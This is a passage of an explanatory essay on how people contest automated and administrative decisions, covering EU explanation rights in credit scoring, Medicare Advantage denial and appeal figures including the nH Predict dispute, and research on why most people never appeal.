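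A company can still claim that part of the answer is a trade secret, but it must now give the disputed information to the authority or court. That body weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides what the person may see, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains. Austria had a rule that generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret. The data protection blog datenschutz notizen reports that the Court found this rule incompatible with EU law.

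CK won the right to a proper explanation after years of litigation, but the ruling did not give her the phone contract. The contract was for ten euros a month, so almost anyone else would have tried another operator. The ruling mainly helps later applicants, who can cite it without going to the EU Court of Justice themselves.

Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has also given borrowers the right to ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the directive's wording on explanations resembles the GDPR's, which makes the GDPR an important guide to what lenders must disclose.

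### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Suppose a lender wants to lend only to people who will repay. It can't know in advance who will, so it uses a model to estimate each applicant's probability of repayment and refuses everyone at or below a threshold, say 90%. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong. It is wrong in the most basic sense if the applicant would have repaid. It is also wrong by the lender's own standard if her real circumstances put her probability of repayment above 90% but the model's estimate did not.

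In the paper's notation, the lender should compare the threshold τ with p(x), the true probability of repayment given the applicant's real characteristics x. It actually uses p̂(x̃), its model's estimate from the data on file, x̃. The two probabilities can differ because the model is inaccurate (p̂ differs from p) or because the data on file are wrong (x̃ differs from x).

The usual methods of explaining a model only examine p̂. For example, a counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an extra €300 of monthly income. The Court suggested something close to this in CK's case. An applicant who accepts the refusal can use the information to qualify next time. But the explanation only describes how the model behaves, so it doesn't show whether the model is accurate.

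Sometimes an explanation reveals something that seems absurd, such as that an applicant might have improved her chances by asking for a larger loan. Freiesleben and colleagues show that if she is right that a larger request shouldn't help, the model is making an error somewhere among applicants similar to her, but its estimate for her may still be right. The lender could admit the flaw and stand by the refusal.

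They argue that three kinds of evidence should lead a lender, by its own standards, to reverse its decision. One is an error in the applicant's data that changes the result. Another is disagreement between models. If several equally good models give different answers about the applicant, the lender has no good reason to rely on the one it used to refuse her. The third is a fact that the model did not take into account and that outweighs its prediction. For instance, a student whose essay is flagged by cheating-detection software might have a recording of herself writing it. They interpret the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as already entitling people to such evidence, but companies may well dispute this.

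Explanations can still be useful despite their argument, because applicants know things about themselves that the lender doesn't. If a counterfactual points to an applicant's income, and she knows the lender recorded the wrong figure, she has a strong case. US credit law supports this kind of check. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), when a lender refuses an applicant based on a credit score, the reasons it gives must concern factors it actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal factor.

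But a true reason can still be impossible to check. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant whose lender cites "insufficient credit history". Unless she can see the evidence, she can't tell whether the assessment was accurate or whether the lender treated similar applicants the same way.

### Corrections

A correction can therefore achieve more than an explanation, if people can see the data they need to correct. They can most easily get the data they supplied themselves. Errors in inferred data, or in the category a company has put them in, are harder to find because companies do not always disclose this information. Only about two-thirds of the authorities that answered Custers and Heijne's question said that companies usually do. Of the 100 replies Wulf and Seizov received, 65 contained no personal data, but the two had asked about automated processing, not for a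 full copy of their files.

A successful correction also doesn't guarantee a different decision. Suppose the lender recorded a monthly income of €2,100 when the applicant earns €2,900, and its model put her probability of repayment at 85%. If the true income raises the estimate to 93%, above the lender's cutoff, the error caused the refusal, but if it raises the estimate only to 89%, still below the cutoff, the refusal stands. The share of disputes that end in a corrected file is therefore not comparable to the overturn rate for appeals, and will usually overstate how many people got a better decision.

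The number of credit-file disputes in the United States doesn't show how many people found an error themselves, because companies file many disputes in bulk for paying customers. The European research on access requests doesn't show this either. Wulf and Seizov did not ask any organisation to correct anything, and Custers and Heijne studied only the right of access.

### Whether explanations lead people to challenge decisions

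An explanation may make people more likely to challenge a decision, but it can also persuade them that the decision was right. Policymakers often assume that people will challenge more decisions if they understand them better. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses public submissions on Australia's ethical framework for AI, found that submitters saw an explanation as a necessary step towards a challenge.

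For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each read a fictional letter in which their city accused them of renting illegally and warned of a penalty of up to €21,750. The scenario drew on a partly automated system that Amsterdam had planned but had not deployed by January 2024. Software would estimate how likely a reported home was to be an illegal rental, and an official would then investigate. None of the participants had faced such an accusation themselves.

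All 21 people wanted to know why the city had flagged them, and what they would do next depended on the answer. If they had broken the rules and the city could prove it, they would accept the warning. If they had a licence, they could clear up the mistake. Some wanted to question the algorithm, but only if they had never rented out the home, because that would be hard to prove.

The researchers then showed them a common kind of technical explanation, a list of factors showing how much each had raised the risk score. The street code added 3.87, for instance, and a field on whether the report was anonymous added 2.5. The list did not give participants what they needed. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. People who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they didn't see how they could use the information. Those with experience of AI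 fairness were the ones willing to question the model itself, including the weights in the explanation.

Many participants also wanted an independent third party, with both legal and technical knowledge, to question the city for them. Some thought people could realistically challenge the system as a whole only as a group. The participants were responding to an imagined case, and they were a small group that included many engineers, computer scientists and lawyers. If even they could do little with a list of weights, most other people will probably do no better.

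An explanation can also discourage a challenge without giving any real reason. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes research by Langer and colleagues on "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content. People noticed when an explanation was missing, but an empty one could satisfy them, especially if the inconvenience was small. The result could therefore apply to a deleted post or a ten-euro phone contract, but it may not carry over to decisions as serious as the loss of a job or a home.

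Experiments on explanations tend to measure how fair a decision seems to people rather than whether they would appeal. A lender could test the effect on appeals by sending fuller explanations to a random half of the applicants it refuses and comparing how many in each group appeal. To interpret a drop in appeals, the lender would also need to compare the share that succeed. That share should be higher with fuller explanations if they mainly persuaded people with weak cases to give up. If the explanations placated everyone equally, the share would stay about the same, and more of the wrong refusals would go unchallenged.

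## Does a low appeal rate mean the decisions are right?

Neither a low appeal rate nor a high overturn rate shows how many of the decisions are right, because appeals test only the decisions that people challenge. Checking the others takes a separate review, which rarely happens. Some of the best evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, where the US health department's inspector general has studied both the refusals that patients appealed and a random sample of all refusals. Doctors, other staff and software all play a part in these refusals, and the figures don't separate their roles.

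### Why silence may be harmless

Most decisions may be correct. An insurer that rejects a duplicate bill gives the patient nothing to complain about. If only people with good cases appeal, a well-run system will have a low appeal rate. Some wrong decisions also cost too little to be worth an argument, such as a copyright claim that takes a few cents of advertising revenue. Others are resolved without an appeal, as when a doctor's office corrects a bill and resends it.

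The threat of appeals may also make decision-makers more careful. An insurer that expects patients to contest bad refusals has a reason to avoid making them, and then few patients need to appeal. But this protects everyone only if the insurer can't tell who will appeal. UnitedHealthcare is one of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In December 2022, one of its working groups explored using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. An insurer could use such a model to correct its mistakes before anyone complained, or to take care only with the patients likely to appeal.

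### Refusals of nursing care in June 2024

In June 2026 the inspector general's office, HHS OIG, published a study of requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing or therapy after a hospital stay. The study covered 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage (PALTmed, *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials*, 2026).

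According to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of the prior authorization requests studied from June 2024, and individual companies' rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they appealed. The insurers refused 40% of requests for people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% for everyone else.

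Half of the requests went through naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare's parent company. It refused 14% of them, while insurers that handled requests themselves refused 11% and other contractors refused 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed refusals, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's Payer Issues).

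HHS OIG concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients medically necessary care, and it was also concerned about the refusals that nobody appealed. Even patients who won their appeals got care later than they would have without the refusal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that an initial refusal delayed post-hospital care by five to six days on average.

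### The role of naviHealth's software

naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need from the experience of similar patients. The Senate report describes a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. The program appears to have projected a stay of 16.6 days, and the patient's lawyer said that naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17.

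Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth, alleging that the nH Predict program took the place of doctors in refusing care. UnitedHealth Group denies this, and its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls the program a "care support tool". Nurses and therapists who work as care coordinators may approve care but not refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who reviews the patient's records and decides. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left open whether the program is used to make coverage decisions. The case was still ongoing in August, when the plaintiffs filed *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026).

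A predicted length of stay is also most relevant to when an insurer stops paying, whereas HHS OIG counted refusals of admission. However, a January 2022 naviHealth presentation describes a coordinator using nH Predict in hospital "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the program decided admissions.

The timing of the rise in refusals also doesn't show whether nH Predict caused it. UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of nursing-facility requests in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, which the Senate report calls the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. But UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth began some work for its plans, including reviews of nursing-facility care, in July 2019. Refusal rates can also be high without nH Predict. Insurers refuse far more requests for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term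 hospitals, and the court accepted that naviHealth does not use the program for those. The program may have influenced some of the refusals in June 2024, but there is no good public evidence that it made them.

### What appeal figures can prove

Suppose insurers refuse 1,000 requests for nursing care. At the rates HHS OIG found, patients appeal 180 of the refusals and win 171 times. Nobody knows how many of the other 820 refusals would have been overturned on appeal. If patients had appealed all 1,000, the total overturned could have been anywhere from 171 (17%) to 991 (99%).

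The same calculation works for any system. Let *a* be the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, *v* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the unknown share of unchallenged decisions that would also fall on appeal. The share of all adverse decisions that would fall is then

*a* × *v* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

Since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between *a* × *v* and *a* × *v* + (1 − *a*). This range is 1 − *a* wide, so its width depends only on the appeal rate. A higher overturn rate moves the range up without narrowing it. When people appeal only 0.3% of decisions, as with marketplace health claims, the range covers 99.7 percentage points, and we can learn almost nothing from the appeal figures about the decisions nobody appealed.

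HHS OIG published a second report in June 2026 on two more expensive kinds of care. The table uses figures KFF compiled from both reports.

| Type of facility | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of refusals that would fall if all were appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
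| Long-term hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

The appeal figures alone don't prove that insurers make far worse decisions about nursing facilities than about the other two. The overturn rates suggest it, but the ranges overlap almost completely.

The true nursing figure is probably well above 17%, provided that insurers reverse refusals on their merits. It could be as low as 17% only if every patient who didn't appeal would have lost. Only nine of the 180 appeals failed, so even if all nine were among the weaker half of the cases, 81 of the 90 patients in that half won. It would be strange if the success rate then fell to zero among the patients who came closest to appealing but didn't.

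### Who appeals, and why appeals succeed

The 95% can't be applied to everyone, because people who appeal differ from people who don't. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes how this biases estimates based on appeals. People tend to appeal when they expect to win, which makes the unchallenged decisions look worse than they are. But others have good cases and can't afford an appeal or find a lawyer, which makes the unchallenged decisions look better than they are. An immigrant's decision to appeal a deportation order can also depend on whether the government is detaining them, which has nothing to do with whether the order was right.

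Ho and his co-authors cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where human judges decide claims for benefits. The study could not distinguish the error rate in cases that nobody appealed further from the rate in all cases. At least in that system, the lack of a further appeal was not a sign of a better decision. Appeals also miss errors in the claimant's favor, because someone who wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to complain.

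A reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong, either. On YouTube, an uploader wins if the rightsholder doesn't reply in time. An insurer may reverse a refusal because the appeal included a test result missing from the first request, and the refusal may have been reasonable without it. KFF suggests that a Medicare Advantage insurer may also reverse a refusal so that the case doesn't reach the independent reviewer, because losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to grant them all. If every patient appealed, granting them all would cost much more, and the insurer might start to defend its refusals.

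When an appeal succeeds with new paperwork, the first decision may still have been wrong. In one case that HHS OIG examined, an insurer refused a CT scan for a woman with endometrial cancer. Her doctor appealed with additional information, and the insurer approved the scan five weeks after the original request. A panel of doctors working for HHS OIG read the original request and found that it had already contained enough to justify the scan, even though the appeal record makes it look as if the doctor had left something out.

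### What a random audit found

That case comes from HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit of randomly chosen decisions, whether or not anyone had complained. The auditors took 250 refusals to approve treatment in advance and 250 refusals to pay for treatment already given, issued by 15 large insurers in the first week of June 2019. After they dropped 70 ineligible cases, experts in Medicare's rules checked every remaining file, and doctors read the medical records when the decision depended on medical need. If a doctor thought the treatment was necessary, a panel of three had to reach a consensus.

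The auditors estimated that 13% of the refusals of permission, or 1,631 of the 12,273 that week, were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. At the same pace, that would be about 85,000 a year. The other 87% were for care that did not meet the rules, which supports the view that most refusals are justified. Judging by appeals would have suggested a much higher share of wrong refusals, because Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 75% of the appealed refusals in 2014–2016.

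But appeals corrected few of the mistakes. In only 3% of all refusals, the insurer had refused care that met the rules but then reversed itself within three months, usually after an appeal. More than three-quarters of the wrongful refusals therefore still stood when the auditors asked for the files. Insurers reversed every wrongful refusal in the sample that somebody had appealed, though there were only a handful. This suggests that appeals worked when people made them, but that most people did not appeal.

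The audit also caught a software error. One insurer's system was supposed to send certain bills to staff, but because of a programming mistake it picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist and treated the therapist as out of network. The insurer refused to pay $108 and discovered the mistake only when HHS OIG asked for the file. It then found that 163 other bills might have the same problem. A $108 bill is hardly worth appealing, so a fault like this can keep producing wrong decisions for a long time.

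The 13% is an estimate for one week in 2019 across all kinds of treatment, so it can't be applied to nursing-facility refusals in 2024. The auditors also depended on the records insurers gave them and on their reviewers' judgement. Some refusals they counted may have been lawful. Insurers are allowed to add their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, and the government's guidance was too vague for HHS OIG to say which criteria were not allowed.

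### Mashaw's argument against relying on appeals

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, studied how the US government decided claims for disability benefits in the 1970s. Officials and judges made these decisions, not software. As Ho and his co-authors recount, Mashaw called appeals "mysteriously selective" and recommended that agencies check samples of their decisions instead. A proper sample shows whether errors are scattered or follow a pattern. It also directs attention to the system, whereas an appeal corrects one case and the agency may learn nothing from it. By the early 2000s, the Social Security Administration had found that cases kept coming back to its judges on appeal for much the same reasons, with little effect on how the judges decided.

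*How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) argues that disability is a matter of degree and that some mistaken decisions do far more harm than others. Refusing someone in a permanent coma is a terrible error. But a 55-year-old with high blood pressure and chronic back pain may be so close to the legal line that either answer is defensible, and a mistake there does society little harm. Mashaw therefore rejects a simple comparison between the value of a claim and the cost of deciding it. An average disability claim was worth about $30,000, and the government spent less than $500 deciding it, so by that comparison it would be worth increasing administrative spending by 60% to make decisions just 1% more accurate.

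Mashaw thinks that most cases reaching a hearing are of this second kind. Federal courts were then reversing or sending back nearly half the benefit refusals that people appealed to them. If the cases were close, that high rate could just mean that reasonable people disagreed, rather than that the system was "wildly out of control". Hearings would then serve mainly to make the outcome acceptable, and quality checks should concentrate on finding the clear errors.

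This doesn't fit the nursing-facility figures very well. If those appeals were close calls, we would expect insurers to have upheld many of their refusals, but they upheld only 5%. An error that does little harm to society may also do great harm to the person affected. A sample helps people outside it only if the agency corrects their decisions too, while an appeal can get a patient into a nursing facility within a week.

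Automation strengthens Mashaw's argument in one respect, because the same programming fault can affect every similar case. Citron (2008), a law review article on automated government decisions, argues that systematic quality control can partly replace hearings where automation has made them ineffective.

The best reply to Mashaw is that appeals can reveal patterns if someone analyses them together. Reviewing a random sample can waste time on kinds of case known to have few errors, and the sample may contain too few of any one kind to explain what is going wrong. Ho and his co-authors recommend looking for judges, issues or types of case with unusually many appeals or reversals. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) reports that this kind of data analysis significantly improved the quality and consistency of disability decisions at the Social Security Administration. Ray had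 helped run the office that did the work, so this is partly an insider's account.

HHS OIG's 2026 study used appeals in much the same way. A 95% overturn rate is a strong reason to investigate nursing-facility refusals, although it can't show how many of them were wrong. The office recommended that the agency that runs Medicare find out what was going wrong in the first reviews and why refusal rates varied so much between insurers and contractors. The agency did not explicitly accept or reject the recommendations.

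## Why do most people not challenge a decision?

In the sample HHS OIG audited, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed every wrongful refusal that somebody appealed, but most of the wrongful refusals still stood months later. To challenge a decision, a person has to learn that it was made, see it as wrong and hold somebody responsible. They then have to know they have a right to appeal, find out how, gather evidence before the deadline, think it worth the trouble, and keep going if the first answer is no.

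People drop out at each of these steps, and small losses add up. In a hypothetical case where four in five people got through each of the eight steps, only 17% would reach the end. Removing one step would raise that to just 21%. A low appeal rate can therefore result from many small obstacles, and fixing one may achieve little unless most people drop out at that step.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) gives the standard account of this path. Its three main steps are naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means recognising that an experience was harmful. Blaming means holding a person or organisation at fault and believing that something could be done about it. Claiming means asking them for a remedy. If they refuse, even partly or just by stalling, there is a dispute.

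Felstiner and colleagues give the example of shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. For years, the workers took for granted that they would have trouble breathing after a decade in the job. They could seek compensation only after they came to see this as a disease and held their employer or the manufacturer responsible. The researchers argue that most potential disputes end in these early stages, so courts and complaints offices never hear of them.

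### Noticing a decision and seeing it as wrong

People can't challenge a decision they don't know about, and a job applicant whom a program ranks too low for an interview may hear nothing. More than half of the people in Wulf and Seizov's British survey didn't know whether an algorithm had ever made a decision about them. They would probably have liked to know. When Consumer Reports' *Many Americans concerned about AI, algorithms* asked people to imagine that an algorithm had decided whether they got a job interview, 83% wanted to know what information it had used.

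A social media platform shadowbans someone when it hides or demotes their posts without telling them. Tech Policy Press' *Shadowbanning* describes a Center for Democracy & Technology survey of over a thousand American users, in which nearly one in ten believed this had happened to them. Some of them may have written posts that few people liked, and other users may be shadowbanned without suspecting it.

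This makes the first step very hard to study, because researchers need to know who was injured before they can find out why some people notice an injury and others don't. Felstiner and colleagues suggest using records that don't depend on complaints, such as loan contracts that researchers can check for unfair terms. HHS OIG's random audit used insurers' files in much the same way.

People who do notice a decision against them are often quick to disagree with it. On Reddit, volunteer moderators and automated filters take down about a fifth of posts. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after they had lost a post. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate.

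A decision is harder to judge if you don't understand the rules. Pollitz, Pestaina and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims*, looked at insured Americans whose insurer had not paid for care they thought their plan covered. Of these, 65% found it difficult to understand what their insurance covers, and 52% had difficulty with the statements that explain what the insurer will pay. People in this position may struggle to tell a mistake from a legitimate exclusion. The survey can't show whether the confusion or the refusal came first, though, since people who misunderstand their plan may also have more claims refused.

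### Knowing about the right and how to use it

The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* (June 2026) has the most detailed figures on why people don't appeal. It covers 4,589 privately insured adults under 65, interviewed between July and October 2025. Of these, 21% said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member. The survey doesn't distinguish refusals by software from refusals by staff.

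Nearly nine in ten of these people blamed the insurer, but only about half appealed. So in this setting, few people failed to appeal because they had nobody to blame. That doesn't contradict Felstiner and colleagues, because the survey included only people who remembered a refusal and so had already passed the first step. It may be harder to know whom to blame when several organisations share a decision, as when a phone company turns down a customer because of a credit agency's score.

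The table shows the reasons the other half gave for not appealing, and people could give more than one. The figures for care refused in advance come from AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026). The figures for unpaid claims come from Fierce Healthcare's *21% of adults experienced a coverage denial in the past year*.

| Reason for not appealing | Insurer refused care in advance | Insurer refused to pay afterwards |
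|---|---|---|
| Doubted that it would make a difference | 43% | 55% |
| Not sure they had the right | 34% | 56% |
| Not sure whom to contact | 32% | 34% |

Fierce Healthcare describes the 55% as people who believed an appeal *would* make a difference. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the Commonwealth Fund lists doubt about the result among the main reasons for not appealing. The percentages are less precise than you might expect from the size of the survey. By rough calculation, only about 300 people in the first column and 200 in the second had a refusal and didn't appeal.

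Even so, the Commonwealth Fund's previous survey, from 2023, also found uncertainty about rights. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta, 2024) reports that over half of the people who didn't challenge an unexpected medical bill weren't sure they had the right to. People may be less sure of their rights over bills than over care refused in advance because a doctor who is waiting to treat them can tell them what to do, whereas a bill arrives after the treatment is over.

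KFF (2023) asked 3,605 insured adults whether the law allowed them to appeal an insurer's refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Only 40% said yes, while 9% said no and 51% weren't sure. Three-quarters didn't know which government agency could help them. Being refused doesn't seem to teach people much, since 69% of those with a denied claim still didn't know whether they could appeal.

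When insurers refuse a claim, they have to tell the person about the right to appeal, so many people must be missing the notice or not understanding it. The notice's design may matter. Connecticut now requires insurers to put a prominent, plain-language notice about the state's free help service on the front page of every refusal, and Pollitz and colleagues report that the service has received more cases as a result.

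Even people who know they can appeal may not know how. *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (West, 2018) surveyed 519 social media users who had experienced content moderation. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that 230 of them appealed and 245 did not. Some of those who didn't appeal said they didn't know how, and others expected no reply. Their reasons had some basis, since users who did appeal complained that platforms gave no instructions or never answered. The appeal rate in this survey, almost half, is far above the rates in the platforms' own records, probably because people report the decisions that mattered to them, as they do in health insurance.

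### What an appeal costs

Researchers in public administration use the term administrative burden for the difficulties people face when they deal with an institution. They usually divide it into learning costs (finding out about a right and how to use it), compliance costs (filling in forms, collecting evidence and meeting deadlines) and psychological costs (such as stress, stigma and feeling powerless). The surveys above mostly measure learning costs, but the other two can be just as great.

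The Commonwealth Fund also held focus groups with 45 people whose insurers had refused to cover care. One woman, whose insurer wouldn't pay for an ultrasound, described being passed from one person to another and waiting days for someone to return her calls. A man whose wife had cancer asked eight people the same question about a genetic test and got eight different answers. The insurer agreed to pay part of the cost only after the oncologist sent more information. Patients can't provide that kind of medical information themselves, so they depend on their doctor having time to send it.

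Whether an appeal is worth this effort depends on the chance of success and what is at stake. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 30% of those who challenged a refusal to approve care in advance got the care their doctor had recommended, and another 25% got approval for something else. A third of those who challenged an unpaid claim got the bill reduced or cancelled. For someone with a $1,000 bill and a one-in-three chance of having it cancelled, an appeal would save about $330 on average, but it might take several hours on the phone and usually a wait of a month or more. Many people would accept that, but someone with a $60 bill would be sensible to pay it. The people who said an appeal wouldn't make a difference were too pessimistic if they meant that appeals never work, though their own cases may have been weaker than those of the people who appealed.

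An example from England suggests that a simpler procedure would not solve most of the problem. Homeless people who are refused help by their local authority can request an internal review. Officials, not software, make these decisions. Cowan, Dymond and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsidering Mandatory Reconsideration*, explain that applicants only have to ask within 21 days. They need no knowledge of the law, and a more senior officer then reconsiders the whole case.

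Very few rejected applicants ask for a review. Local authorities turned down 57,520 applicants in 2014, or about 90 per authority every six months. But 61% of the authorities that answered a survey had received five or fewer review requests in the first half of that year. Large cities push up the average, so the typical authority turned down fewer than 90 applicants, but rejections still far outnumbered review requests.

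To find out why, the researchers spent about a year at each of two authorities in 2000 and 2001, observing officials and interviewing unsuccessful applicants. They identified several reasons, including fatigue. An applicant who has just been through the whole process and lost may have no energy left for another round, however simple it is. In a later study, managers at two of three authorities said they generally advised people to get specialist advice before asking for a review, which may also make the procedure look harder than it is. Cowan (2016) points out in *Homelessness internal reviews* that an applicant who doesn't seek a review loses the right to appeal to a court later.

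### Fear of making things worse

Some people don't challenge a decision because they fear the consequences. In the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, patients said that while they waited for the insurer's answer, their doctor's office or hospital had threatened to send the unpaid bill to a debt collector. They worried about their credit scores. One man in his thirties paid for his laboratory tests without appealing because he was busy and afraid the debt might hurt his credit, although he admitted he didn't know how credit worked.

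Applicants for British student visas who asked the Home Office to review a refusal couldn't make a fresh application while the review was pending. Organisations that dealt with these students told government inspectors that this rule and the long wait regularly deterred people from asking for a review (Mullen, 2021, *Internal Review Systems and Administrative Justice*). A student who needed to start a course in September might be better off applying again, even if the refusal was plainly wrong.

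There is much less evidence on fear of retaliation. It is plausible wherever people still depend on the organisation they would have to challenge. A driver who needs a ride-hailing app for work, or an employee whose manager can cut their shifts, may not want to be known as a troublemaker. We can learn little about such cases from the insurance surveys, because an insurer has few ways to punish a member for appealing.

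### Giving up after the first refusal

Most people do something about a problem, but they rarely file a formal appeal. Of the people with denied claims in KFF's 2023 survey, 84% took some action over their biggest insurance problem, such as ringing the insurer or asking their doctor for help, but only 15% filed a formal appeal. Among insured people whose problems remained unsolved, just over half had stopped trying to solve them.

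Officials decide who gets Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit, and many people who challenge their decisions stop after an internal review. Since 2013, claimants have had to ask the benefits department to reconsider before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. Mullen's figures cover April 2013 to March 2019, when the department made 3.3 million initial decisions and registered 750,000 requests for a review. It changed the award in 15% of the reviews it completed, and 41% of completed reviews led to an appeal, so at least 44% ended with neither. Yet claimants won about two-thirds of the cases that reached a tribunal hearing.

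Claimants who stopped after the review might not have won as often, since people with stronger cases are more likely to continue. But the review was a poor guide to their chances. Organisations that support claimants told a parliamentary committee that they warned people to expect almost nothing from it. Someone without an adviser could easily have taken the second refusal as confirmation of the first. Mullen also notes a concern among critics of internal review that being refused twice is itself harmful.

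The department says that claimants win at tribunals largely because they bring new evidence, though it has published no figures to support this. If that is right, many people with good cases lacked the evidence they needed at the first two stages. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, patients don't have to decide whether to appeal further, because when a plan upholds its refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer.

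### Does automation itself discourage people?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people are less willing to challenge a machine than a human. Chao and Choi (2026) describe six experiments with more than 2,500 business students and working adults. Participants imagined a workplace dispute, such as a colleague taking credit for their work, with a bonus or promotion at stake. They then learned that either a manager or an AI system had decided for or against them.

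When a decision went against participants, they thought it fairer if it came from the AI rather than a person, and they were less inclined to question or appeal it. It made no difference who had decided when the outcome was in their favor. They seemed to regard AI as unemotional and therefore impartial. The difference disappeared when the researchers reminded them that algorithms often reproduce human biases.

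However, an American survey experiment by the research organisation RAND found little evidence that people would hesitate to hold someone accountable for an algorithm's bad decisions (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, 2023). If anything, respondents were slightly more likely to turn to the law when an algorithm had made the decision than when a human had.

Both results could be right. The RAND respondents considered decisions that were presented as problematic, whereas Chao and Choi's participants had to judge for themselves whether the decision was fair. Automation may make people slower to see a decision as wrong without making them less willing to challenge it once they do. In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, it would affect naming more than claiming. But the experiments also differ in other ways, such as the kind of decision and whether a challenge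 meant a lawsuit or a complaint at work, so this is only one possible explanation.

The effect probably also depends on the type of decision. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, cites several studies in which people considered human decisions fairer than algorithmic ones, for example in criminal justice. In another study, people judged humans and algorithms equally fair at tasks that require mechanical skills. A defendant might therefore be more willing to challenge a risk score than a judge's assessment, while an employee might accept an automated shift rota.

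All of these people responded to imagined decisions or judged fairness in the abstract, and nobody had to find a form or meet a deadline. The best real-life comparison is YouTube, where uploaders dispute automated copyright claims about half as often as manual ones. That fits Chao and Choi's result, but the manual claims also involve harder cases, so the difference doesn't show that automation discourages people from disputing claims.

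People may also dislike having to appeal at all. Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 295 people about an imagined bank loan. Participants generally preferred a human to check the decision before they received it, rather than review it afterwards if they appealed. Article 22 gives people the right to human review on appeal.

### Do people appeal more when it is easier?

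People appeal more often in some settings where appealing takes little effort. Users of the biggest social platforms in the EU can complain online in a few steps, and in Medicare Advantage a doctor can file the appeal. In both settings, people challenge a far larger share of decisions than do members of marketplace health plans, who often face an unpaid bill on their own.

These differences show that a low appeal rate isn't inevitable, but not how much of it is due to the procedure, because the decisions themselves are too different. YouTube's uploaders can also dispute a copyright claim online, yet they rarely do, perhaps because most claims do them little harm. The homeless applicants had a great deal at stake and a simple procedure, but few of them used it.

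Appeal rates also vary widely among insurers that follow the same federal appeal rules. Within Medicare Advantage, the rate at CVS Health was about twelve times the rate at Kaiser. Comparing an insurer with a social network is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of a simpler form.

An insurer or platform could measure that effect by randomly selecting half of the people it refuses and either offering them a one-click appeal or also sending the appeal form to their doctors. It could then compare how many people in each half appeal, and use the overturn rates to see whether the additional appeals were mostly strong or weak.

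### Who drops out

Felstiner and colleagues argued that class, education, work and social contacts affect whether people recognise an injury and act on it, so they expected the people who appeal to be unrepresentative of those who don't. Recent surveys support parts of this, but they mostly measure what people know and understand rather than who appeals.

Language is the clearest barrier. In the KFF survey, 30% of insured adults had difficulty understanding the statements that explain what their insurer will pay, compared with 45% of those who took the survey in Spanish. About a third of these Spanish speakers said insurance documents were only sometimes or never available in a language they preferred.

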